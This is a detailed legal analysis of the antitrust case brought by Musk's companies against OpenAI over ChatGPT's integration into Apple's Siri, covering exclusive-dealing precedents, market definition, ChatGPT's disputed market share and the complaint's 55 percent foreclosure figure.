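Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing between competitors, without asking what effect they had. They judge most others by the rule of reason, under which an agreement is illegal only if it does more harm than good to competition. This is the natural test for a deal like this one, in which Apple acts as a distributor for OpenAI's product. The Supreme Court extended the test to minimum retail prices set by manufacturers in a 2007 case about a Texas handbag shop. When the case returned to the Fifth Circuit, that court affirmed its dismissal because the shop's owner had failed to describe a plausible relevant market, according to 600 Camp, a blog on the court's decisions.

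In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out the test in three steps:

1. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harmed competition, and thereby consumers, in the relevant market. Higher prices, lower output or worse quality would be direct evidence. Indirect evidence is market power plus some reason to think the agreement harms competition.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a benefit to competition, such as a better product.
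3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could reasonably have achieved the benefit in a way that harmed competition less.

If the plaintiff cannot show such an alternative, some courts then weigh the harm against the benefit.

Nearly all rule-of-reason cases over 45 years failed at the first step, according to a brief by law professors that the Supreme Court cited in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021). To pass it, Musk's companies would need to show, for example, that chatbots became worse or more expensive than they would have been without the deal. Grok's loss of users does not prove this, because those people may have been using another chatbot they liked just as much. Courts use a very similar sequence for monopolisation, so the Section 2 claims will depend mostly on the same evidence.

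### When exclusive dealing is illegal

The leading case on exclusive dealing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tampa Electric Co. v. Nashville Coal Co.* (1961). A Florida power company had promised to buy all the coal for a new power station from one supplier for 20 years. Just before the first delivery, the supplier backed out, saying that the contract broke antitrust law. The lower courts agreed. They compared the expected purchases with the 700,000 tons of coal that the Florida peninsula used each year, which made the contract look enormous.

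The Supreme Court reversed them because they had chosen the wrong market. It rejected the attempt to confine the market to Florida, since some 700 producers, most of them in the Appalachian coalfields, could have supplied the power station. The contract covered less than 1 percent of their output. The Court held that a judge should identify the product, then the area in which sellers compete for the buyer's business, and then ask whether the contract closes off a substantial share of that market. A contract's large dollar value matters little by itself.

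Musk's companies face the same problem of scale. ChatGPT answers all the chatbot requests that go through Siri, but these seem to be a small share of the prompts that people send to chatbots across all devices. Under *Tampa Electric*, a court would probably measure the deal against that larger total, unless the plaintiffs can show that rivals had no other practical way to reach iPhone users.

Parts of the ruling also help the plaintiffs. The Court repeated its earlier holding that a contract with no exclusivity clause can count as exclusive if its "practical effect" is to stop the buyer from using a competitor's goods. It told judges to consider the relative strength of the parties and the probable future effects on competition, as well as the percentage of the market affected. The coal supplier was one of hundreds, whereas OpenAI is the market leader. In a young industry, a small early loss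 of data might also have large later effects if the data feedback loop is strong.

In its reply brief of November 2025, Apple argued that every case the plaintiffs cited involved provisions that demanded exclusivity "expressly or in practice", and that no court had accepted their theory (MLex, 2025). The federal appeals court in Philadelphia considered provisions that had this effect in practice in *ZF Meritor v. Eaton* (2012). Eaton, the dominant maker of gearboxes for heavy trucks, offered truck makers rebates if they bought most of their gearboxes from it, and the court upheld a verdict that the arrangement was exclusive in effect. Musk's companies would have a much stronger case if they could point to a similar penalty or reward in Apple's contract.

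#### The Microsoft case

According to JURIST, the plaintiffs draw on *United States v. Microsoft*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2001. Microsoft's Windows ran on nearly all personal computers. Its managers feared Netscape's web browser because developers might write programs for it that would work on any operating system. To keep Netscape small, Microsoft gave internet providers a place on the Windows desktop in return for promoting Microsoft's own browser. AOL, the largest provider, agreed to supply other companies' browsers to no more than 15 percent of its subscribers. Microsoft had deals of this general kind with 14 of the 15 leading providers in North America.

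The super-app theory clearly resembles the theory in the Microsoft case. The theory is that a platform owner worries about software that would make its platform replaceable, and shuts that software out of an efficient route to users. But Microsoft was the platform owner in that case, and Apple, the platform owner here, is no longer a defendant. The plaintiffs now have to use the Microsoft case against OpenAI, whose product got the favoured position.

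The Washington court also gave the best-known figure for foreclosure. An exclusive contract usually has to close off roughly 40 or 50 percent of the market to violate Section 1, it said, but a monopolist's exclusive contracts can violate Section 2 at a lower level. Musk's companies put the share at 55 percent, and OpenAI disputes their calculation. If the true share is well below 40 percent, their Section 1 claim is weak and their monopolisation claim depends on proving that OpenAI is already a monopolist. Even that may not help them, because the court's lower threshold was for contracts that really were exclusive.

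#### The Fifth Circuit cases

Neither *Microsoft* nor *ZF Meritor* binds Pittman, but the Fifth Circuit's decisions do, and one of them is unfavourable to the plaintiffs. In *BRFHH Shreveport v. Willis-Knighton* (2022), a hospital operator claimed that a dominant local rival had pressured Louisiana State University (LSU) into ending its cooperation with the operator. The court found no unlawful agreement. LSU had an independent reason to stop cooperating, according to 600 Camp, because a year before the alleged pressure it had accused the operator of breaching their contract. The monopolisation claim also failed, because the operator had not plausibly alleged that the rival came close to closing off a substantial part of the market.

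Apple is in the same position as LSU in that case. If Apple had its own reasons for not adding Grok, regardless of what OpenAI wanted, the plaintiffs will struggle to blame OpenAI. But if the record shows that Apple was ready to add another chatbot and stopped after OpenAI objected, their case would differ from the hospital's. The hospital case also ended on the complaint alone, whereas Pittman will have evidence from discovery.

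An appeals court could still overturn a jury verdict. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit threw out a $340 million award that a small syringe maker had won from Becton Dickinson, a much larger one, for attempted monopolisation. The judges thought the smaller company had not shown that the misconduct, which included false advertising, excluded competitors from the market. Lewis Brisbois' *Reversal of $340 Million Jury Award Shines Light on Evidentiary Requirements* criticises the decision for judging each act separately. The law firm points out that the same court had upheld a verdict in the earlier *Page Airways* case by considering several improper acts "taken together".

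Musk's companies would prefer the *Page Airways* approach because their evidence consists of several pieces that look modest alone: a request for exclusivity, ChatGPT's privileged place in Siri, the absence of any other chatbot there, and Grok's alleged treatment in the App Store. But Apple ran the App Store and decided which chatbots to admit to Siri. A jury can count those acts against OpenAI only if it finds that OpenAI agreed to them or caused them.

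### The Google case

*United States v. Google* is the closest recent precedent, and it also involves the iPhone. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022. Users could switch search engines in the settings, but Mehta found that few did, and he treated the deals as exclusive. The deals covered about half of all general search queries in the United States.

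Two parts of Mehta's reasoning help Musk's companies. He recognised that a default can shut out a company even when users can choose something else. He also accepted a form of the data feedback loop, finding that Google's deals deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve.

The facts differ from those in the Google case in ways that mostly favour OpenAI. Google was on by default, while the ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. Apple stood to lose billions of dollars if it replaced Google as the default, whereas OpenAI reportedly pays it no cash. Google had also held around 90 percent of its market for more than a decade. Musk's companies must prove antitrust injury, which the Justice Department did not have to do as a government plaintiff seeking an injunction.

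Mehta ruled on remedies on 2 September 2025, a week after Musk's companies sued. He barred Google from exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini chatbot app, but declined to make it sell Chrome. He included Gemini to prevent Google from using the same methods to dominate generative AI. In December he added that Google's default contracts, including those for AI apps, could last no more than one year. Google appealed in January 2026.

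The plaintiffs can cite the order to show that a judge recognized that distribution deals might decide which chatbots succeed. But Mehta still lets Google pay Apple for a prominent position, as long as Apple remains free to promote Google's competitors. If OpenAI describes its contract accurately, the contract seems to satisfy the main rule that Mehta imposed on Google, which he had already found to be a monopolist.

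There is less guidance on AI partnerships. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at Berkeley, noted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission had investigated such partnerships and identified risks in exclusive cloud deals and revenue sharing, but had not filed a complaint. He regards Microsoft's campaign against Netscape as a limited precedent. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that a federal judge in California threw out an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users, who alleged that Microsoft had harmed OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. The ruling has little direct bearing on the iPhone deal because the cloud contract restricted OpenAI's supply of computing power, not its access to users.

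### Business reasons for choosing one chatbot

If the plaintiffs prove harm to competition, OpenAI may still defend the deal by pointing to its benefits. It would likely use arguments Apple made in its motion to dismiss. Apple argued that a company may consider quality, privacy, safety, technical feasibility and commercial terms before it takes on a partner, MacRumors reported. OpenAI can also argue that the integration gave iPhone users a new free feature, and that starting with one chatbot let Apple release it sooner.

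These reasons are reasonable, because a phone maker that sends its customers' questions to an outside company has to check how that company handles them, and every extra partner means more testing and negotiation. But courts check whether such reasons are pretexts, and a benefit to the defendant alone does not count. In the *Microsoft* case, the company defended its deals with internet providers by saying it wanted developers to concentrate on its own platform, and the judges replied that this was just another way of saying it wanted to preserve its power.

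The plaintiffs reply that Apple could have set standards for privacy and safety, admitted every chatbot that met them, and let users choose from a menu, much as iPhone owners already pick a search engine for the Safari browser. The Fifth Circuit accepted an argument of this kind in *Impax Laboratories v. FTC* (2021), when it upheld a finding that two drug companies could have settled a patent dispute without one paying the other to delay a cheaper painkiller.

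Apple's plans support the plaintiffs, because the reported Extensions feature is more or less the menu they describe. OpenAI's offer to drop its source-code argument also makes it harder for the company to argue technical difficulty. But a menu that Apple had nearly finished in 2026 may not have been practical in 2024. The Supreme Court also warned judges in *Alston* not to demand the least restrictive arrangement imaginable.

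The contract also poses a problem for the argument about user choice. If the non-exclusivity clause means what OpenAI says, Apple could have offered such a menu without OpenAI's permission. The plaintiffs would then be objecting to Apple's choice, and Apple is no longer in the case.

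## Does OpenAI have a monopoly in chatbots?

ChatGPT is well ahead of its rivals, but published estimates of its share in 2026 range from 42 to 81 percent, depending on what the analysts counted. Musk's companies call this a monopoly, while OpenAI denies that it has monopoly power. Whether it has monopoly power matters most for the claims of monopolisation and attempted monopolisation, though the Section 1 claim also requires a defined market.

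A plaintiff can prove monopoly power directly, usually by showing that a firm charges far more than it could in a competitive market. Such proof is rare, so most plaintiffs instead try to show that the firm has a dominant market share and that barriers keep newcomers out. The Fifth Circuit said in *Domed Stadium Hotel v. Holiday Inns* (1984) that a defendant normally needs a share of at least 50 percent, and in *Exxon v. Berwick Bay* (1984) that courts rarely find monopolisation below 70 percent. Estimates of ChatGPT's share range from below 50 percent to above 70 percent.

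### How courts draw a market

The usual way to define a market is the hypothetical monopolist test. Judge James Boasberg explains it with pencils in *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), his ruling in the government's case against Meta. Suppose one company made every pencil. If it would earn the most by charging about 5 percent more than the competitive price, pencils are a market of their own. If that increase would drive too many customers to pens, the market also includes pens.

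If one company owned ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and all the other chatbots, would a 5 percent price increase send so many people back to search engines that the increase was unprofitable?

Most people pay nothing for a chatbot, though, so a 5 percent price increase would not change what they pay. Facebook and Instagram are also free, so Boasberg asked instead whether a single owner would make them about 5 percent worse. A chatbot's owner could make it worse by adding advertisements, giving free users a weaker model or letting them send fewer messages. Boasberg acknowledged that nobody can observe what a hypothetical company would do, so he looked at what people had switched to in practice.

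The evidence he valued most was an experiment by John List, an economist who testified for Meta. List measured how 6,000 people used their phones for four weeks. He then paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two thirds. For each app, List divided its share of the freed time by its share of the person's time before the payments. A ratio above 1 suggested that people were using the app as a substitute. When people cut their Facebook use, the ratio was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok and 2.1 for YouTube.

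An economist could run the same experiment on ChatGPT by paying people not to use it. If they switched mostly to Gemini and Claude, the result would support the plaintiffs' definition of the market. If they switched disproportionately to ordinary Google searches, that definition would be too narrow.

### The market in the complaint

The complaint defines the market as general-purpose generative AI chatbots in the United States. It excludes search engines, coding assistants and image tools, on the grounds that a person who wants to draft a letter, discuss it and then plan a holiday cannot do all that with a list of links or a picture generator.

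Leaving out search engines is the hardest of the three choices to defend in 2026, because Google now answers many questions itself. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that Graphite, a marketing agency, found AI Overviews, the AI-written answers at the top of Google's results, in 62 percent of US searches. Google's AI Mode, which lets users hold a conversation, had 491 million visits to its US web version in August 2026.

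Counting AI Mode alone would not make the market much larger. Graphite counts more than 76 billion visits a month to the largest AI services worldwide, of which 8.8 percent, or about 6.7 billion, come from the United States. AI Mode would add roughly 7 percent to the American total. AI Overviews could add far more, because people see them in most searches. But someone who glances at a summary while looking for a website is hardly using a chatbot, and a court would have to decide how many of those searches replaced a question to ChatGPT.

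The case for leaving out coding assistants and image tools is better. The test is whether people would switch from ChatGPT to these tools if ChatGPT got slightly worse. The tools may well lose customers to ChatGPT, since chatbots can also write code and make pictures, but the test doesn't count those losses. Few people who use ChatGPT for letters and recipes would turn to a coding assistant. Programmers might, and they are probably among the heaviest users.

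Courts also consider less formal evidence, including whether an industry treats a product as a separate category. The main traffic-measurement firms rank AI assistants separately from search engines, which helps the plaintiffs. But Boasberg gave more weight to what consumers do than to how different two products look, and a judge who followed him would want evidence of whether consumers switch between AI assistants and search engines.

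### The planned price rise

The complaint's main evidence on price is OpenAI's plan to raise its monthly subscription from $20 to $44 by 2029, an average increase of about 22 percent a year over four years.

This price increase is more than four times the 5 percent in the hypothetical monopolist test. The test also involves a single company that owns all the chatbots, whereas OpenAI would be raising its price while subscribers could still switch to Gemini or Claude. A company that could do so year after year without losing too many subscribers would have considerable power over its market.

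But the plan does not show that OpenAI could raise the price without driving customers away. It records what managers hoped or expected, and they can drop it if a competitor stays at $20. The plaintiffs would have stronger evidence if OpenAI had raised the price and kept its subscribers.

Some of the price increase may also pay for better quality, since a subscription in 2029 will presumably buy a much better chatbot than one in 2025 did. Boasberg rejected a similar argument about rising prices from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which said that Meta had in effect raised its price by showing more advertisements. He found that the advertisements and the apps had both improved in the meantime. He added that if Meta could profitably have shown that many advertisements years earlier, it would have done so.

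OpenAI could likewise ask why it did not charge $44 in 2025 if it already had a monopoly. Musk's companies can answer that a young company often keeps its price low until people depend on its product. That is a reasonable answer, but it describes power that OpenAI hoped to have later, so it supports the claim of attempted monopolisation better than the claim that OpenAI is already a monopolist.

Advertising is the closest thing to a price rise so far for people who use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI began showing ads in early 2026, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that about 17 percent of daily users had seen them by May, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Anthropic responded with Super Bowl ads in February that promoted Claude as an ad-free chatbot. Claude's share of visits to chatbot websites rose from 2.3 percent in October 2025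 to 9.6 percent in September 2026, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026).

That looks like the kind of switching that keeps a company from making its product worse. But the cause is uncertain. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also brought it attention in those weeks, while Mreža's *Tko pobjeđuje u utrci AI chatbotova?* mainly credits improvements to Claude and a campaign to get people to install it. Visits to ChatGPT's website also rose, from 5.7 billion in January to 5.9 billion in September, so Claude may have grown mostly by attracting new users or people who used both.

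### How large is ChatGPT's share?

Musk's companies say that ChatGPT has at least 80 percent of the market by web use and takes more than 90 percent of the revenue among mobile chatbot apps. They also cite testimony from an OpenAI executive that put ChatGPT's share at 85 percent in 2024.

The testimony is the hardest of these for OpenAI to dismiss, because the number came from its own executive. But it describes 2024, and other measures for that year are lower. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* reports that ChatGPT had 65.3 percent of the world market in December 2024, by Sensor Tower's count of monthly users.

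The revenue figure counts only spending in mobile apps, so it leaves out subscriptions bought on websites and contracts with companies. It also excludes free chatbots, however many people use them, so a high revenue share partly reflects OpenAI's success at selling subscriptions through phones. The figure is also becoming outdated. Sensor Tower estimated that consumers would spend over $4.2 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026, up from $1.83 billion a year earlier.

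The latest counts vary widely. Playtech's *ChatGPT își revine spectaculos și atrage peste 81% din traficul chatboturilor AI* also reports the Graphite study, which has the highest figure for ChatGPT.

| Data | Period in 2026 | What it counts | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Grok | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite, in Playtech | July to September | Visits to websites and apps, worldwide | 81.4% | 5% | 6.8% | 1.9% | Left out |
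| Similarweb, in Infobae | September | Visits to websites, worldwide | 56.4% | 25.0% | 9.6% | 2.3% | Not listed |
| Sensor Tower, in Business Standard | May | Monthly users, 25 national markets | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| App data in Mreža | February | Daily app users, United States | 42% | 25% | Almost 4% | Over 15% | Not listed |

Counting visits favours the chatbot that people open most often. Counting monthly users gives someone who tried Gemini once the same weight as someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day. It also counts people twice if they use two chatbots. Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *New Data* that 20 percent of chatbot users were using at least two of the apps by the end of 2025, up from 5 percent two years earlier.

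The top two rows both use Similarweb's data and include September, but they differ by 25 points. The difference comes from apps. By Graphite's count, ChatGPT had 61.35 billion visits in September, of which only 5.9 billion were to its website, so about nine tenths came through the app. Gemini had 5 percent of some 76 billion visits, or 3.8 billion. Its website received 2.6 billion of those, which leaves about 1.2 billion for its app, less than a fortieth of ChatGPT's total.

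Graphite's figure of 81.4 percent for ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with Sensor Tower's data, in which ChatGPT has 1.11 billion monthly users and Gemini has 662 million. One possible explanation is that many people use Gemini as the built-in assistant on an Android phone, which a count of app visits could miss. Graphite also compared only six chatbots and left out Meta AI and Microsoft's Copilot. Its figure is therefore probably too high as a share of the whole market, but it suggests that ChatGPT's users are unusually active.

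Website counts leave out apps, where ChatGPT gets most of its visits. They also leave out chatbots inside other products, so they understate the use of Copilot, which Microsoft builds into Windows and Office, and probably of Meta AI, which many people use inside WhatsApp or Instagram. ChatGPT's answers through Siri are left out for the same reason.

Musk's companies defined the market as the US, so US figures should matter most. Measured by app users, those figures are worse for the plaintiffs than the worldwide ones. Kantrowitz reported that the app-analytics firm Apptopia found ChatGPT's share of daily US app users fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later. Grok's share rose from 1.6 to 15.2 percent over the same period. Mreža puts ChatGPT's share at 57 percent in August 2025, when the companies sued.

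Even web visits, the plaintiffs' own measure, do not clearly support their claim that ChatGPT has an 80 percent share. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* puts its worldwide share at 75.7 percent in February 2025, six months before the complaint. Its share in the United States was about two thirds in November 2025, according to Rambler's *ChatGPT занимает две трети рынка чат-ботов*. The plaintiffs may have used another firm's data or a shorter list of competitors, and their expert will have to defend that choice.

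Time spent may be a better measure than any of these. Boasberg observed that companies with free apps compete for people's time, and a person who talks to a chatbot for an hour is worth more to its owner than one who opens it and leaves. Average time in the Grok app rose from under 14 minutes a day to almost 22 between August 2025 and February 2026, according to Mreža, and Claude's users tripled theirs to more than 30 minutes between June 2025 and early 2026. These figures don't measure market share, but they suggest that people are using ChatGPT's competitors for more than brief visits.

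### Could competitors catch up?

A large market share is not monopoly power if competitors can quickly take it away. Musk's companies say that barriers to entry protect ChatGPT. Apart from the data feedback loop, the most plausible barriers are the enormous cost of training and running models, ChatGPT's fame, users' habits, and access to phones and other devices.

There is some evidence that habit keeps people using ChatGPT. By Mreža's measure of user loss, ChatGPT lost 25 percent of its app users in February 2026, while Claude and Grok each lost about 36 percent. But people may also stay because they think ChatGPT is better.

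OpenAI told the court that, as of 2 February 2026, xAI had not produced any internal documents about the barriers it said it faced. Discovery was still in its early stages, and the plaintiffs may have produced such documents since. If they have none, their case will depend on experts and OpenAI's own documents.

The growth of competitors is the best evidence against high barriers to entry. Gemini's share of web visits rose from 13.6 to 25.0 percent between October 2025 and September 2026. Google could promote Gemini through Android and its search engine, however, so this is weak evidence that a company without such products could succeed. Claude's growth is stronger evidence, since its monthly web visits rose from 157 million to a billion even though Anthropic has no phone operating system or search engine.

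But both companies had a great deal of money. Perplexity, a smaller company, reached about 6 percent of daily US app users in October 2025 but had fallen below 2 percent by February. The barriers may be low for very large companies and high for others. That would not help xAI much, because it belongs to SpaceX and can hardly claim to be a small newcomer.

Musk's companies can point out that most of ChatGPT's lost share did not come from customers leaving. Its visits were flat for seven months and then rose almost 20 percent to a record in September 2026, according to Graphite. If existing users mostly stay, OpenAI may still have power over them even while new users choose other chatbots. Because a falling share normally suggests weakening power, the plaintiffs would need evidence that users stay despite higher prices or worse service.

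### Which year counts?

Musk's companies want damages and an injunction, which concern different periods. Damages depend on whether OpenAI had monopoly power while the deal was allegedly hurting xAI, from December 2024 onwards. Pittman would decide on an injunction by looking at the market in 2027 and where it seems to be going.

*FTC v. Meta* shows how much the date can matter. The FTC sued in December 2020, accusing Meta of protecting a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It defined the market as apps for keeping up with friends and family, which included Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. It excluded TikTok and YouTube, saying people used them for entertainment.

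While the case went on, Meta competed with TikTok by filling its apps with short videos that an algorithm picks for each user. By January 2025 Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook, and 7 percent of their time on Instagram, looking at content from friends. After a six-week trial, Boasberg ruled on 18 November 2025 that TikTok and YouTube belonged in the market and that Meta had no monopoly. He accepted that the FTC's narrower market might have existed when the FTC sued. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, notes that it made no difference whether Meta had been a monopolist when it made the purchases.

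The same could happen to the plaintiffs' market. Google's search engine is becoming more like a chatbot, much as Facebook became more like TikTok. ChatGPT's share of US app users also fell by 15 percentage points in the six months after the complaint.

Steptoe's *musings on meta* says Boasberg's decision to assess the market at the time of trial was critical to the outcome of the FTC's case, but that rule does not apply to the whole Texas case. The FTC sued under a law that lets it stop only conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will", in the opinion's words (quoted in Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge*, 2025). That law does not govern private claims for damages, so Musk's companies can recover for 2025 even if OpenAI has no monopoly in 2027. The 2026 figures are a much bigger problem for their request for an injunction.

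Those figures also indirectly affect the claim for damages. Apptopia's data suggest that rivals took 24 percentage points of the US app market from ChatGPT during 2025, so its position at the start of that year was probably less secure than its share implied. The plaintiffs could reply that OpenAI had monopoly power at the time and lost it only because Google, one of the richest companies in the world, spent heavily to catch up.

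Gonzalez Rogers's June 2026 remark about "fierce competition" would help OpenAI less than it seems to. It referred to AI in general, and companies can compete hard over models, engineers and business customers while one of them dominates consumer chatbots. The remark also comes from a scheduling order, as Mondaq explains, and she had not defined a market or heard evidence on any company's share of it.

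Market definition and monopoly power are mainly questions of fact, as Boasberg noted, citing the Fifth Circuit's 1980 decision in *Mid-Texas Communications v. AT&T*, among others. With estimates as far apart as 42 and 81 percent, Pittman could reasonably leave the matter to a jury if the rest of the monopolisation claim survives. The FTC's case also went to trial. Boasberg refused to reject it on summary judgment in 2024, though he warned that it faced hard questions, and he ruled against the FTC after the trial.

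## How much of the chatbot market did the iPhone deal close to rivals?

The deal probably closed only a small part of the market to rivals, although the public version of the court record omits the only share an expert has calculated. In their complaint, Musk's companies put the share at "up to 55 percent", but that figure counts every Siri request as a prompt that could go to ChatGPT and to no other chatbot. OpenAI says hardly anyone used the integration. The plaintiffs can still argue that a few extra prompts matter a great deal to a young competitor, but whether they do depends on how much a chatbot learns from its users.

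### The 55 percent figure

The calculation uses a figure Apple gave at its developer conference in June 2024, 1.5 billion Siri requests a day worldwide. For these to be 55 percent of all potential chatbot prompts, people must have been sending about 1.23 billion other prompts a day, since 1.5 / (1.5 + 1.23) is 0.55. That is plausible for late 2024, because Sam Altman said that December that ChatGPT alone handled a billion messages a day.

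The trouble lies with the 1.5 billion. Siri answers most requests itself and passes only some to ChatGPT. If f is the fraction it passes on, then ChatGPT's gain as a share of all prompts is

share = 1.5f / (1.5f + 1.23)

The table applies this formula to several illustrative values of f, because neither Apple nor OpenAI has published the real one. The last column replaces the 1.23 billion with a later count of about 2.57 billion messages a day. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports that users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, which gives that daily figure.

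| Fraction of Siri requests that reach ChatGPT (f) | Share of prompts, using the complaint's implied total | Share of prompts, using ChatGPT's volume in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 55% | 37% |
| 50% | 38% | 23% |
| 25% | 23% | 13% |
| 10% | 11% | 6% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.6% |

By the complaint's total, Siri would have to pass on more than half of its requests for the share to reach 40 percent, the low end of what courts usually look for in a Section 1 case. By July 2025, the month before Musk's companies sued, the share would have been below 40 percent even if Siri had passed on every request. The last column leaves out prompts sent to other chatbots, which makes its shares too high, although Siri's traffic may also have grown since 2024.

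The real fraction must have been far below half. People use Siri to set alarms, make calls and play music, none of which needs a chatbot. They also talk to it on watches, speakers and older phones. When the integration went live on 11 December 2024, it worked on only six iPhone models, and Apple left it off by default. The plaintiffs took their number from 2024, and for more than eleven months of that year Siri could not have sent ChatGPT any requests.

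The plaintiffs define the market as the United States but use worldwide figures. iPhones are much more common in the United States than elsewhere, so for any given f, the American share would probably be somewhat higher than the table suggests, which favours the plaintiffs. It would not be several times higher unless Americans also use Siri much more than they use chatbots.

Musk's companies chose the word "potential" with some care, since not every potential prompt reached ChatGPT. They can argue that the figure measures how much traffic the deal put within OpenAI's reach. In 2024 it was reasonable to expect that people would soon ask their phones harder questions, and courts may consider the probable future effects of an exclusive contract. But this argument works only if Apple committed that future traffic to OpenAI. Apple kept control over which questions left Siri, and in January 2026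 it turned to Google's Gemini for the models behind the new version of Siri.

### The fight over the number

In its September 2025 motion to dismiss, OpenAI objected that "up to 55 percent" could mean anything from zero to 55 percent, and that the figure assumed ChatGPT could get all of Siri's traffic. According to MLex's summary, OpenAI also argued more broadly that the plaintiffs had alleged only speculative harm, because iPhone users can freely reach all of ChatGPT's competitors.

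Musk's companies did not need to prove their figure at that stage, and Pittman let the case go ahead without discussing the calculation. The companies later answered, in the October 2026 brief that Koenig described, that the jury should decide how much of the market the deal closed to rivals.

That answer would be stronger if the plaintiffs had a number to show the jury. OpenAI states in its motion that their experts declined to calculate foreclosure shares, according to appgefahren's *ChatGPT in Siri läuft offenbar schlechter als erwartet*, a German report that quotes the passage at length. If so, the plaintiffs are a few months from trial with no expert supporting the best-known figure in their complaint.

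Catherine Tucker, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI's expert, calculated what share of generative AI users had reached ChatGPT through Apple Intelligence. She used several measures, and she took both her data and her definition of the market from the plaintiffs' experts. She also assumed, for the sake of argument, that anyone who used ChatGPT this way was lost to its competitors. OpenAI considers that assumption false, and it favors the plaintiffs, since someone who uses ChatGPT through Siri can also use Grok.

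The public version of the motion omits Tucker's results. According to SMARTmania, OpenAI describes them only as negligible. If she counted users, as the description suggests, the share she found probably overstates the effect on prompts, because it gives occasional users the same weight as daily ones.

The plaintiffs can object that Tucker counted only the people who used ChatGPT through Apple's software as Apple designed it, with several steps in the settings menu. If Apple had offered a choice of chatbots, it might have promoted the feature more, and more people might have used it. Grok's lost prompts would then include some that people would have sent under that arrangement but never did. The criticism is fair, but an expert has to estimate that larger loss before a jury can use it.

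### What OpenAI's records show about usage

A month after the iPhone integration launched, OpenAI judged that it was off to a slow start and lowered its forecast of added weekly users. By the summer of 2025, the results were far below expectations, according to 凤凰网's *关系是这样破裂的？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report.

The integration was still falling short on 25 March 2026, when OpenAI told Apple something that the public filing omits, SMARTmania reported. By then, OpenAI was internally describing the integration as "persistently underperforming". Infobae adds that few people used ChatGPT through Visual Intelligence, the camera feature, either. Much of the problem seems to have been that few people used any of Apple's AI features, the complaint in the title of TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’*.

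OpenAI's first forecast cut is good evidence because it came in January 2025, seven months before Musk's companies sued, when OpenAI had no obvious reason to make the integration look unsuccessful. The March 2026 assessment deserves less weight because OpenAI was by then a defendant that stood to gain from low numbers. OpenAI was also in a dispute with Apple, which gave it another reason to complain.

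The deal could still have brought OpenAI many users, though, even if the result was disappointing. If OpenAI had expected 100 million new weekly users and got 30 million, its managers would have called that a failure, but Grok's managers would have been very pleased with the same number. The published comments describe how far the result fell short of hopes, so they are little help in estimating how large it was.

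OpenAI announced early in 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, 9to5Mac reported. A hypothetical 9 million weekly users of the iPhone integration would be about 1 percent of that total, and 90 million would be about 10 percent. The higher figure would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI's managers were writing.

9to5Mac also notes that ChatGPT had passed 200 million weekly users in August 2024, so its weekly users more than quadrupled in the period that includes the integration. Not all of that growth came from the deal, though a juror might connect the two. ChatGPT was growing rapidly before Apple launched the feature, and its later growth included people with Android phones and people who use it only on a computer. OpenAI's forecast is a better guide to what the deal contributed because it covered only accounts gained from Apple's software.

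凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's executives feared Apple would quickly find another AI partner and that OpenAI would then lose its early access to Apple's enormous user base. This fear helps the plaintiffs, because the executives evidently saw value in being the first chatbot on the iPhone, and for a while the only one. It also suggests that they did not believe the contract protected them from a second partner.

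### Other ways to reach iPhone users

A court that measures foreclosure also considers how else rivals can reach users. iPhone owners can use Grok, Claude and Gemini through App Store apps or in a browser, and on recent iPhones they can assign a chatbot to the Action button on the side of the phone. X Corp. also builds Grok into X, which gives it a route the others lack.

A chatbot can reach iPhone users very quickly through its own app. On 27 January 2025, less than seven weeks after ChatGPT arrived in Siri, an app from the Chinese company DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. DeepSeek had no deal with Apple and had been almost unknown to American consumers a month earlier. Its popularity faded, so its rise is better evidence that a rival can get people to try a chatbot than that it can keep them. Grok's standalone iPhone app reached American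 users only that January, so nearly all of the app's growth took place while ChatGPT was integrated into Siri.

The *Microsoft* case gives Musk's companies a reasonable answer. Microsoft argued that anyone could download Netscape's browser, but the judges in Washington held that a monopolist can break the law by closing off the efficient routes to users, even if it leaves less efficient ones open. The plaintiffs can argue that Siri's suggestions are the efficient route on an iPhone.

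Two differences weaken the comparison with 1990s browsers. Downloading a browser then could take an hour or more over a telephone line, while installing Grok takes less than a minute. And by OpenAI's account, Siri was the favoured route to ChatGPT on the iPhone but also the poorer one. People opened the ChatGPT app more often than they called ChatGPT through Siri, which makes it hard to call Siri an efficient route. The plaintiffs would have a stronger argument if they said a better design would have made it efficient, but that argument again depends on Apple's future choices.

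### How prompts improve a chatbot

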